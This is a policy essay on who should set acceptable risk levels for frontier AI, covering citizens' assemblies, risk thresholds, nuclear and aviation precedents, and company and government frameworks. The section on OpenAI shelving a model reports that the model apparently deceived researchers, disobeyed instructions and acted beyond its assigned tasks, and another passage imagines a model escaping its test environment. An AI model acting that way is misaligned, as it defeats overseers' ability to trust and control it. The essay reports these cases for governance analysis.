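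An assembly that closely matched the population raised participants' ratings of fairness by about 60% of a standard deviation, compared with parliament deciding alone. The gain fell by about half if graduates, or people who had initially disagreed with the participant, held 5 percentage points too many seats. It disappeared when those who had disagreed held 20 points too many, while an excess of graduates reduced it less. Graduates objected to that excess as much as other participants did, so participants were not simply favouring members like themselves.

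These standards are hard for a real panel to meet. Even a perfectly random panel of 150 would be off by more than 5 percentage points about one time in five on a question that splits the public evenly, before accounting for people who decline to serve. The public rarely hears about such imbalances, but opponents of a binding decision would have good reason to look for them.

### Advisory or binding power

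Goldberg and colleagues showed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland five pairs of imaginary panels with randomly varied features, and asked which panel in each pair they preferred. People were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a panel if its decisions were binding than if it advised politicians. They liked a recommendation followed by a referendum about as much as advice alone. People also preferred panels that were large, reached a clear majority and included politicians as well as citizens.

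Goldberg and colleagues conclude that citizens are very reluctant to give panels binding power. A gap of 4.1 points is small for such a strong conclusion, although it was similar in all three countries. People who had taken part in a panel and people who trusted other citizens were more open to binding decisions, but neither group clearly favoured them. Between 40% and 50% of respondents in each country had never heard of such panels, so opinions could still change a lot.

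Newer evidence suggests that a panel's advice may add no more legitimacy than advice from other sources. Graham's *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (2026) compared citizens' assemblies with five other sources of advice in an experiment with 2,376 people and 42 policy issues. Decisions seemed more legitimate with an assembly's advice than with none, but experts and written consultations had a larger effect. People on the losing side viewed the process more favourably when it included advice, but were no more willing to accept the result.

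Real panels may also earn less trust than the hypothetical panels described in experiments. In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, Már and Gastil studied panels in three American states and found that voters were, on average, either unsure about them or inclined to distrust them. People in an experiment have just read a neutral description of how the panel works, whereas voters may know only that a group of strangers has told them what to think.

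Referendums did better than assemblies in both the Irish and the Northern Irish experiments, which fits Lafont's view that people want a say of their own. But this does not prove her right about who may decide, because people's willingness to accept a decision does not show whether the body that made it had the right to. In the Irish language dispute, 58% of strong unionists and nationalists would not accept an unwelcome decision from an assembly, and 82% of moderates would. Neither figure shows whether the assembly would have the right to decide, even if a legislature had lawfully given it the dispute.

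## Who sets the acceptable level of risk from frontier AI today?

The companies that build frontier AI models mostly decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Laws in the European Union and California require the largest developers to write down how they manage risk, but let the developers decide what level is acceptable. In aviation and nuclear power, government agencies set the acceptable level of risk.

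### Two kinds of threshold

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers predetermined safety measures once an AI model has it, such as guiding a novice through making a dangerous virus.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explained how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the steps that lead from the model to the harm and works out how capable the model would have to be for the risk to exceed that level.

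Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that *N* people a year would try to use a model for such an attack, that a share *b* of them would get past its safeguards, and that the model would raise each one's chance of success by *u*. If the resulting risk is small, it stays within a limit of *T* a year as long as

$$N \times b \times u \le T$$

If the limit is 1 in 10,000, there are 10 would-be attackers a year and safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts, *u* can be at most one percentage point. A model that helps attackers more than that has crossed the capability threshold, and the company has to improve the safeguards before releasing it.

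A company can roughly estimate *u* by having people attempt related but harmless tasks with and without the model. *N* is much harder to know. If there were really 100 would-be attackers, a company just within its capability threshold would be taking ten times the risk it intended. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use risk thresholds to help set them.

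Companies can also choose capability thresholds without estimating the risk. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that capability tests can contain an unstated risk tolerance. A company that releases every model below a certain score has accepted some level of risk, even if it has never estimated that level.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators set their limits

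The aviation and British limits below come from Koessler and colleagues, and the limits for American and French reactors come from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*.

| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| American aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing |
| British nuclear plants | A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable; below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable |
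| American nuclear reactors | 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to the reactor core |
| French nuclear reactors | 1 in 100,000 a year for reactor failure |

Regulators derived the aviation limit from the accident record. According to their guidance, serious accidents had happened about once in every million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators did not want new designs to exceed that rate of one system-caused accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic faults and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight hours.

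The British and aviation limits are closer than they look. If an aircraft had 100 such faults, each as likely as the limit allows and each fatal to everyone on board, someone who flew 100 hours a year would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from one each year, which is between the two British figures.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, published its risk limits for nuclear power in 1988, on the recommendation of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. It invited comments and revised the limits in 1992. The HSE considered the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving, and set the yearly limit for workers at 1 in 1,000, higher than for the public. Between the "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable" levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to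 the benefit.

American nuclear regulators also consulted the public on their safety goals, published in 1983, and compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal. In both countries the public could comment, but officials chose the numbers. Passengers influenced the aviation limit only indirectly, by continuing to fly when accidents were about as common as the limit allowed.

Behrens and Özcan find the same division of labour in the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries. Government agencies define acceptable risk, companies have to show that their products meet the standard, and inspectors check that they do.

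A regulator for AI could not simply copy a number from another industry, because the numbers differ too much. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable levels ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Some regulators are also much stricter about larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for a yearly accident that kills 10 × *N* people is

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000 \times N^2}$$

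This formula allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of ten deaths but only a 1 in a billion chance of 1,000. For an AI disaster that killed a million people, it would allow a chance of one in a million billion. Nobody could show that an AI model met such a limit because, unlike with aircraft, there is no record of similar disasters to learn from.

### What companies have decided

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. According to Raman and colleagues, the companies also agreed that input from a range of trusted actors was important. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear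 power.

One criterion was whether a company consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators when setting its risk tolerance. Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% because its framework referred to "relevant high-quality research" and information shared through industry forums, neither of which is public consultation. All twelve scored 0% on explaining why their risk tolerance differed from norms in other industries.

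These scores cover only the text of the frameworks, so a company could have consulted people without mentioning it there. But the public exercises that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have described were about how their models should behave, not how much catastrophic risk to accept.

Most of the frameworks give some indication of which harms are too severe, but none also sets a clear limit on how likely those harms may be. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not specify whether the company would accept a 1% chance of such harm, or one in a million. For some kinds of misuse, xAI's framework sets a lower severity threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

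Senior managers usually make the final decision on acceptable risk. OpenAI's framework says that "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks." Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the decision together.

Companies can also change their own limits without outside approval, though they may have good reasons for doing so. Google DeepMind has had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An earlier version gave doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example, but the 2025 version refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress. Anthropic had committed to pausing development even if competitors carried on, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026 and published a long explanation.

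Several frameworks also let a company take its competitors' behaviour into account. Anthropic's 2025 policy said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's model would then add little risk. This argument is reasonable for one company, but if every company uses it, the least careful developer can set the standard for the rest. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

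### What governments require

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to public safety. They can show they comply by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. The final code, published in July 2025, requires companies to define levels of risk, justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if it is. Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

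According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore challenge a company's judgement that a risk was acceptable. If it did so often, its decisions might gradually establish a limit on acceptable risk.

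California's law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. Such fines give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

The federal government relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An audit can show whether a company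 followed its rules, but not how much risk those rules should allow.

### OpenAI shelves a model

The day before the accord, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October, but internal tests found that it fell short of OpenAI's safety and alignment standards, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. ("Alignment" means that a model does what its developers intend.)

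OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the tasks it was given.

The decision is good evidence that a company's own standards can stop a release, even when it is competing hard and has a launch planned. It is weaker evidence that the standards are strict enough, because OpenAI wrote them, ran the tests and judged the results. A reader of its framework could not have worked out in advance how much deception would be too much, and would find it just as hard to tell whether the next model had passed the same test or an easier one.

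### Who do experts think should decide?

In autumn 2024, researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts about thresholds for advanced AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 166 of the 379 people invited, who worked in universities, government, business and civil society. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

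| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

The experts therefore rejected something close to the present arrangement more firmly than any other option. They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies might play down risks to stay within those thresholds (1.44).

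The panels they preferred are stakeholder panels, which Schuett and colleagues describe as made up of governments, AI companies, academics, civil society groups, affected people and others with an interest. Lay panels are close to the opposite, because organisers of consensus conferences look for members with no professional or political interest in the outcome.

Participants rated input from the general public at 0.66, the lowest of six possible sources, compared with 1.04 for the people most affected by the risks, 1.12 for AI companies and 1.43 for academic and research institutions. Some doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. Experts may naturally value expert advice, and the survey covered thresholds in general, including technical ones based on the computing power used to train a model. Participants might have answered differently if the question had been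 only about how much risk society should accept.

Koessler and colleagues favour regulators, who they say have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set limits on harm to other people. Their view is compatible with the survey if a regulator makes the final decision after consulting others. Raman and colleagues recommend deliberation among many stakeholders. Experts at a 2025 meeting held by the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute went a little further and called for the public to be involved continuously, according to the OECD blog post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

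### Estimating a risk and accepting it

The case for involving the public is strongest if estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe can be separated from deciding what likelihood should require a company to hold back a model. Experts have an advantage in the first task but not obviously in the second.

Suppose experts have studied a new model and put the chance that it causes a catastrophe at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. These figures are invented. The table shows what would follow from three levels of risk tolerance.

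| Highest acceptable risk | If the risk is 1 in 10,000 | If the risk is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Do not release | Do not release |
| 1 in 1,000 | Release | Do not release |
| 1 in 20 | Release | Release |

A society that accepts a risk of at most 1 in a million can forbid the release without knowing which expert is right, because even the most optimistic estimate is 100 times too high. A society that would accept 1 in 20 can likewise allow it without resolving the experts' dispute. In both cases, people who can't follow the technical arguments can still make the decision.

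If the limit is 1 in 1,000, whether a system meets it depends on which experts are believed. Whoever chooses the experts could then decide the outcome without changing the official limit, and a lay panel would face the familiar problem of being swayed by its witnesses. Better research might narrow the range of estimates until it no longer includes the limit. Until then, somebody has to decide what to do when the experts disagree, for example whether one credible estimate above the limit is enough to stop a release.

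### Are the estimates free of value judgements?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot leave value judgments to other people. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

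Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it, which is the division of labour in the table above. Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 1 in 1,000 has accepted the claim that 1 in 1,000 is the right figure, and had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough.

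Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe involves many such decisions. Koessler and colleagues list several that someone has to make before a risk threshold means anything:

- **Period:** Counting only harm within 12 months fits a company's yearly planning, but would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.
- **Cause:** An estimate might include attacks carried out with the model's help but leave out harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.
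- **Comparison:** The added risk from a model looks smaller if the starting point is a world in which rival models already exist.

Two experts who agree on every fact could therefore report different risks. The combined estimate also depends on how their figures are averaged. If one expert reports 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in 100, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200. The geometric average, which some forecasters prefer for very small probabilities, is 1 in 1,000. The release would meet a limit of 1 in 500 only under the geometric average.

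A single number hides all these choices. Participants at the 2025 meeting similarly called thresholds "laden with value judgements", and the OECD warns in its account that numbers can conceal these judgements.

The objection shows that estimates are not purely factual, but the two questions are still different, because people who agree on an estimate and every choice behind it can disagree about whether to take the risk. Many of the hidden choices can also be made openly. Whoever sets the tolerance can first decide which harms count and over how many years, then ask the experts for an estimate on those terms. The experts will still have to make some judgements about the strength of the evidence, but they can at least report how much their answer changes under more cautious assumptions.

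## Could a citizens' assembly set risk tolerance for frontier AI?

In autumn 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Several recent proposals would give ordinary people a say in it.

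### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI models to improve more slowly. Altman agreed within hours, and both promised outside evaluators the kind of access to their systems that employees have. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that agreement among chief executives would not stop the race. The American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down first would give the other an advantage, and American companies cite that fear when they oppose regulation.

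Landemore and Tang compare the race to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each would prefer a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do.

Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at *S* and racing at *H*, and gets nothing if it slows down while a rival races. It should slow down if the chance *p* that all its rivals will do so is high enough:

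$$p > \frac{H}{S}$$

If the shared slowdown is worth 4 and racing is worth 3, the company needs to be more than 75% sure that all its rivals will hold back before it does the same. If each of five rivals is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all five will is only 59%. The company therefore races, although everyone would be better off if nobody did.

Landemore and Tang conclude that companies and governments need assurance about one another more than they need a world authority to coerce them. Assurance requires a way to verify what rivals are doing and a witness all sides believe. When companies choose the evaluators and set the thresholds for judging their own models, the evaluations cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

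Assembly members could not inspect a data centre, so they would still rely on technical evaluators, but they could supply a standard that no company had written. The argument works only if the AI race is a stag hunt, which depends on how dangerous the players think the race is. A government that expects to win safely may prefer victory to a shared slowdown, in which case it would not wait even if it trusted the other players to do so. Austin reports that an official at the US Federal Trade Commission said the country must win the race "absolutely".

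### A faster plan in three tiers

A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had proposed writing a global constitution for AI in three stages:

1. AI chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months.
2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
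3. Citizens' assemblies around the world, combined with referendums where possible, would feed their results into a global assembly that could ratify, change or replace the earlier text.

Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. She expects countries that refuse to take part would lose access to joint safety research or computer chips, though other countries would first have to agree to withhold them.

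A document of this kind could include a rule that AI must never help anyone build a biological weapon, but it would not settle whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a company's safeguards failing is low enough. The plan also calls for the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to start the process, whereas the September proposal depends on independence from them. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies do not control the process.

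### The campaign at the United Nations

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, timed to coincide with the meeting, Davies and colleagues called for "docking points", places in international talks where officials would hear and consider the results of public deliberation from around the world, much of it from community assemblies. According to Connected by Data, the campaign draws on a similar citizens' track for climate policy launched at COP30, the UN climate conference.

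*Citizens' Track on AI* shows that in September the campaign was still designing a toolkit for those assemblies. Its next opportunities are the second UN Dialogue and an AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Aneja and Gupta (2026) explain in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the Dialogue is meant to be a space for governments and others to deliberate. A formal link to the Dialogue would guarantee an audience for a panel's report, but it would not require any company to meet a risk limit.

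### Which decisions suit an assembly?

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), a forum post, is the narrowest of these proposals and the most useful for risk tolerance. It separates four tasks. Xiyue argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which needs specialists and speed. They should not run an emergency response, but they can help set limits in advance on what officials may do in one.

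The review stage is poorly suited to catastrophic risks, because a panel that finds fault after a disaster is too late to prevent it. Review would be more useful after a near miss, such as a model escaping its test environment without doing serious harm.

How much power the assembly should have is a separate choice. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) offers a scale for this, the Democracy Levels, partly inspired by the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The paper's example concerns rules on how AI may persuade people, but the table applies the scale to a risk limit for new models.

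| Level | What happens to the risk limit |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company or government sets it alone |
| L1 | An assembly gives advice, which the authority interprets as it likes |
| L2 | The assembly's limit takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| L3 | The assembly's limit is binding, provided it is feasible and within the assembly's remit |
| L4 | A binding process also starts automatically when a set condition is met, such as plans to deploy a new model |
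| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes |

L1 corresponds to advice only and L3 to a binding decision. L2 is closest to a promise to follow the result, but the authority can refuse if it uses the agreed procedure. A duty to respond has no level of its own, although it can make a large difference to an advisory panel.

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision burdens outsiders who cannot easily opt out, and when its effects are large enough to justify the expense. One plausible example they give is setting the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. They also warn that giving more power to a badly designed process can make a bad decision hard to reverse.

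### Britain's council on medical values

The nearest precedent for an assembly on risk tolerance is the Citizens Council of NICE, the body that advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments are worth paying for. NICE considered itself and its advisers well qualified to judge science but thought they had "no special legitimacy to impose their own social values" on patients and taxpayers. In 2002 it set up the council, whose members reflected the population of England and Wales. They served for three years, and a third left each year.

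NICE wrote the questions, and the council heard experts and discussed each question in the style of a citizens' jury. Some questions concerned how to reduce the harm from smoking, how to assess future costs and health benefits, and whether to use incentives to change people's behaviour. In January 2008 NICE asked whether it should take the severity of a disease into account, and if so, how. Later that year it asked when it should recommend a treatment that cost more than its normal limit, but it did not ask the council to choose the limit.

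The council had no direct part in decisions about particular treatments. Its reports went to NICE's board, which assessed them and decided how to use the findings, according to iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016). NICE then incorporated the council's views into *Social Value Judgements*, a guideline for its expert committees. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* also lists government policy, research, public consultations and the experience of board and committee members as influences on NICE's values.

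Most of the council's members thought NICE should take the severity of a disease into account. In 2022 NICE adopted a formula that counts the health gained from a treatment at up to 1.7 times its usual value if the disease is severe enough. Officials chose that multiplier 14 years after the lay council had endorsed the principle, and after many other influences. By then NICE had replaced the guideline with a statement of principles, though it says much of the original survives in its manuals.

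The council shows that a technical agency can ask lay people about values without asking them to judge the science. It is weaker evidence that their answers would bind anyone. NICE also had less reason than an AI company to resist the advice, because it did not sell the treatments it assessed.

### What if experts disagree about the odds?

Governments and companies disagree about AI's risks, the safeguards it needs and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). So a fixed risk limit may allow or forbid the same model, depending on whose estimate of its risk is used.

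An assembly can also decide what should happen when experts disagree. Suppose 6 of 20 experts think a model's risk exceeds the limit. A majority rule would allow its release, but a rule that lets a quarter of the experts block a model would stop it. The choice between these rules depends on whether it is worse to delay a safe model or release a dangerous one. Lay people can discuss that without knowing which experts are right.

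Someone still has to choose the 20 experts. A company could try to fill the list with optimists, so an outside scientific body would be a safer choice. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the UN already has one with 40 members, which took three months to write the assessment of AI's opportunities and risks that it presented in July.

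### Can people think clearly about tiny probabilities?

People's reactions to a risk depend heavily on how it is described. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 people in 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 in 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly.

Organisers of an AI panel could sway it in the same way without saying anything false. They could describe a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year as a 99.99% chance of no disaster this year, or as about a 1% chance of disaster within a century. If ten companies each run that risk independently, the total is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or nearly 10% over a century.

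The best protection is to give members all these versions, alongside familiar risks of similar size. Organisers can also check for the problem by randomly splitting the panel in two and giving each half different wording, much as South Korea's organisers varied the order of the arguments in their briefing. If the halves give very different answers, the panel has not yet formed a stable view and needs more time. Executives and regulators are open to the same distortions, but usually nobody tests them for these effects.

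### What about evidence the panel cannot see?

Some of the best evidence about a model's dangers is secret because it is commercially valuable, and some could help an attacker. Xiyue cites the risk of helping attackers as a reason to keep assemblies away from technical diagnosis.

A panel setting risk tolerance rarely needs the dangerous details. Members can decide what probability of a biological attack is acceptable without learning how to carry one out. They do need a trustworthy summary of how likely an attack is, and they cannot check that summary themselves. Two teams of evaluators with full access, one chosen by the companies' critics, could each examine the evidence and tell the panel where they disagree. This is weaker than open cross-examination because the panel cannot follow up on answers that involve secret material.

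### Can an assembly keep up?

Companies release new models every few months, while citizens' assemblies last 11 months on average. Even an assembly on how the government of Snohomish County, Washington, should use AI took 40 residents three weekends, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

How much risk people will accept is likely to change more slowly than the technology, so an assembly does not need to consider every model. It can set a limit on the yearly chance of a disaster, and regulators can test each new model against that limit. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* suggests running several juries in parallel and reconvening them quickly, which would help when a new danger falls outside the original question.

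Landemore's first tier would be much faster. In 2025 an AI system interviewed nearly 81,000 users of Anthropic's Claude, in 159 countries and 70 languages, within a week. The respondents were all Claude users who chose to answer, so interviewing more of them would not show what people who never use chatbots think. A sample of that size would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point only if it were random.

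Landemore acknowledges this, and adds that early democratic constitutions excluded women but still gave later generations something to correct. That correction took more than a century, so the comparison is not very reassuring when the reason for using AI is to save time. She also cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. A model used to summarise the world's opinions could therefore skew them towards the values in its own answers.

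A company also has a conflict of interest if its chatbot asks people whether the company should build more powerful chatbots. Small changes in the follow-up questions could affect the answer, and outsiders would struggle to detect those changes. Using models from several companies would help only a little, since all the companies would benefit from a permissive answer.

AI is more useful for saving time on tasks that support discussion between people, such as translating, taking notes and grouping similar proposals. Tang says that in Taiwan AI only facilitated, and participants had to convince the other nine people at their table before an idea could advance. That exercise took an afternoon, but AI cannot make members read a briefing much faster or decide sooner which expert to trust. Barry and colleagues include a critique of replacing participants with simulations. Simulations can predict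 what citizens might say, but unlike citizens, they would not be harmed by a disaster.

An ordinary survey would be quicker still. Austin reports a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That answer is useful evidence that they would accept some delay, but it does not show how much, or what risk they would still find acceptable afterwards.

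### Whose tolerance counts when the risk crosses borders?

If one country accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that an AI model helped start, its neighbours bear much of the risk without agreeing to it. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* warns that institutions created only in Washington and allied forums would leave everyone else "managing the consequences".

A global assembly would address this objection in principle, but with 150 seats shared among about 8.2 billion people, each seat would represent about 55 million. China would have about 26 members and the United States about 6, while most countries would have none. It is hard to imagine an American government halting its leading companies because of such a vote. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to contradict their governments.

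National or regional panels are easier to connect to a body with power. They could hear witnesses from abroad and treat a foreign death as seriously as one at home, though nobody could force members to weigh deaths equally. Several countries could put the same question to separate panels and agree to apply the strictest panel's limit to any model sold in all of them. This would protect cautious countries better, but it might drive a permissive one out of the agreement.

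### Could companies or governments ignore or capture the panel?

According to Austin, President Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against frontier AI companies if they tried to slow development. A government with that attitude could ignore a cautious panel or never convene one. Even Japan's nuclear poll, which the government had sponsored, had little lasting effect once another party took power.

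A subtler danger is that AI companies could capture the assembly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they will fund themselves, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that a government agency supervises the stockbrokers' body, but no similar agency supervises the AI version. A citizens' panel that relied on the companies for money and witnesses would have the same weakness, however fairly the organisers selected its members.

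A compulsory levy on developers, paid to an independent organiser, would remove some of that influence. A law could also oblige ministers to respond to the panel by a fixed date, but neither measure can make a hostile government follow the panel's advice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should focus less on temporary panels and more on lasting publics. This fits Joss's view, based on Denmark, that participation works better alongside a strong civil society.

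### A worked example for the European Union

The European Union is a good place to try this because it already convenes panels of about 150 citizens and can restrict the sale of AI models, but has not set a maximum level of risk. The numbers below are invented.

The panel would set the highest acceptable yearly chance that frontier AI causes or enables a disaster killing at least 1,000 people. This limit would cover all companies together, because small risks from each company could add up to a large one. Members could also say that no level is acceptable, or that the question leaves out something important.

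An independent scientific body would give members a range of estimates of the dangers and of the benefits people would lose by waiting. Members would see the risk limits used for aircraft and nuclear plants, and could call their own witnesses. Organisers could split the 150 members into two panels of 75 that hear different experts, to find out how much the choice of experts affects the result.

Each of the assembly's 150 members would vote in secret on a series of risks, because asking them to agree on one number would produce false precision. The table shows one possible result.

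| Yearly chance of the disaster | Would accept | Would reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 144 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24 | 126 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 66 | 84 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 111 | 39 |
| 1 in a million | 135 | 15 |

If a decision needs 80% of the votes (120), the panel has ruled out a risk of 1 in 1,000 or more and accepted 1 in a million or less. Neither side has 120 votes on the levels in between. This gives two limits, as in British nuclear safety, and regulators could likewise require companies to keep reducing any risk between them. The panel would add its rule for when experts disagree, and members who lost a vote could publish their reasons.

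The assembly would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Probably nobody could show today that a frontier model's yearly risk is below 1 in a million. A limit that strict would amount to a ban if companies had to prove they met it, but might have no effect if regulators had to prove that a company had exceeded it.

The EU's AI Office and its scientific advisers would turn the panel's total risk limit into thresholds. They would divide the total among companies and types of harm, then work out which abilities and safeguards would keep each share within its limit. If the total were 1 in 1,000 and there were ten similar companies, each would get about 1 in 10,000. The Office would publish its reasoning, and some of the panel's members would return to say whether the result reflects what they meant. OpenAI left out that last step when it turned the public's rankings into changes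 to its Model Spec.

The Commission would have three months to reply to the panel. The panel's limits would take effect unless the Commission gave written reasons for changing them and the European Parliament approved the change. This procedure is L2 on the Democracy Levels. EU institutions would have to pass a law to create it, which would give elected politicians a second point of control.

A new panel would reconsider the limits every three years, or sooner after a serious incident or a large change in the scientific estimates. In an emergency, the AI Office could act at once within bounds the panel had set, and a later panel would check whether the Office had stayed within them.

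The weakest step is converting the assembly's risk tolerance into technical thresholds. Officials who favour a model could make it appear to meet almost any limit by choosing optimistic assumptions about attackers or safeguards. Publishing the calculation lets critics find such choices, but it does not settle which assumptions are right.

### How would its legitimacy compare?

| Who sets the limit | Claim to authority | Main weakness |
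|---|---|---|
| A company | It knows the model best | It profits from the release, and outsiders bear much of the risk |
| A regulator | A law gives it the task, and it has expert staff | It has no special standing on how much danger people should accept |
| A legislature | Voters chose its members and can remove them | Members have little time for the subject, and companies lobby them |
| A citizens' assembly | A cross-section of the public has studied the question | Voters cannot remove its members, and most people took no part |

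A company has the weakest claim to set risk tolerance, because nobody can opt out of a pandemic or an attack on the electricity grid by choosing another chatbot. A regulator is more independent, though NICE's admission about social values applies equally to officials who decide how many deaths to risk. Inviting comments, as British nuclear regulators did, gives the public a say but favours people who already have an opinion and the time to write.

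A legislature has the best claim to make the final decision, because voters can punish it for a bad one. But it might not think hard about the number, and could easily leave the matter to an agency, which might accept the companies' own figures. If an assembly decided alone, its members would have studied the question, but everyone else would have to defer to them blindly, which Lafont objects to.

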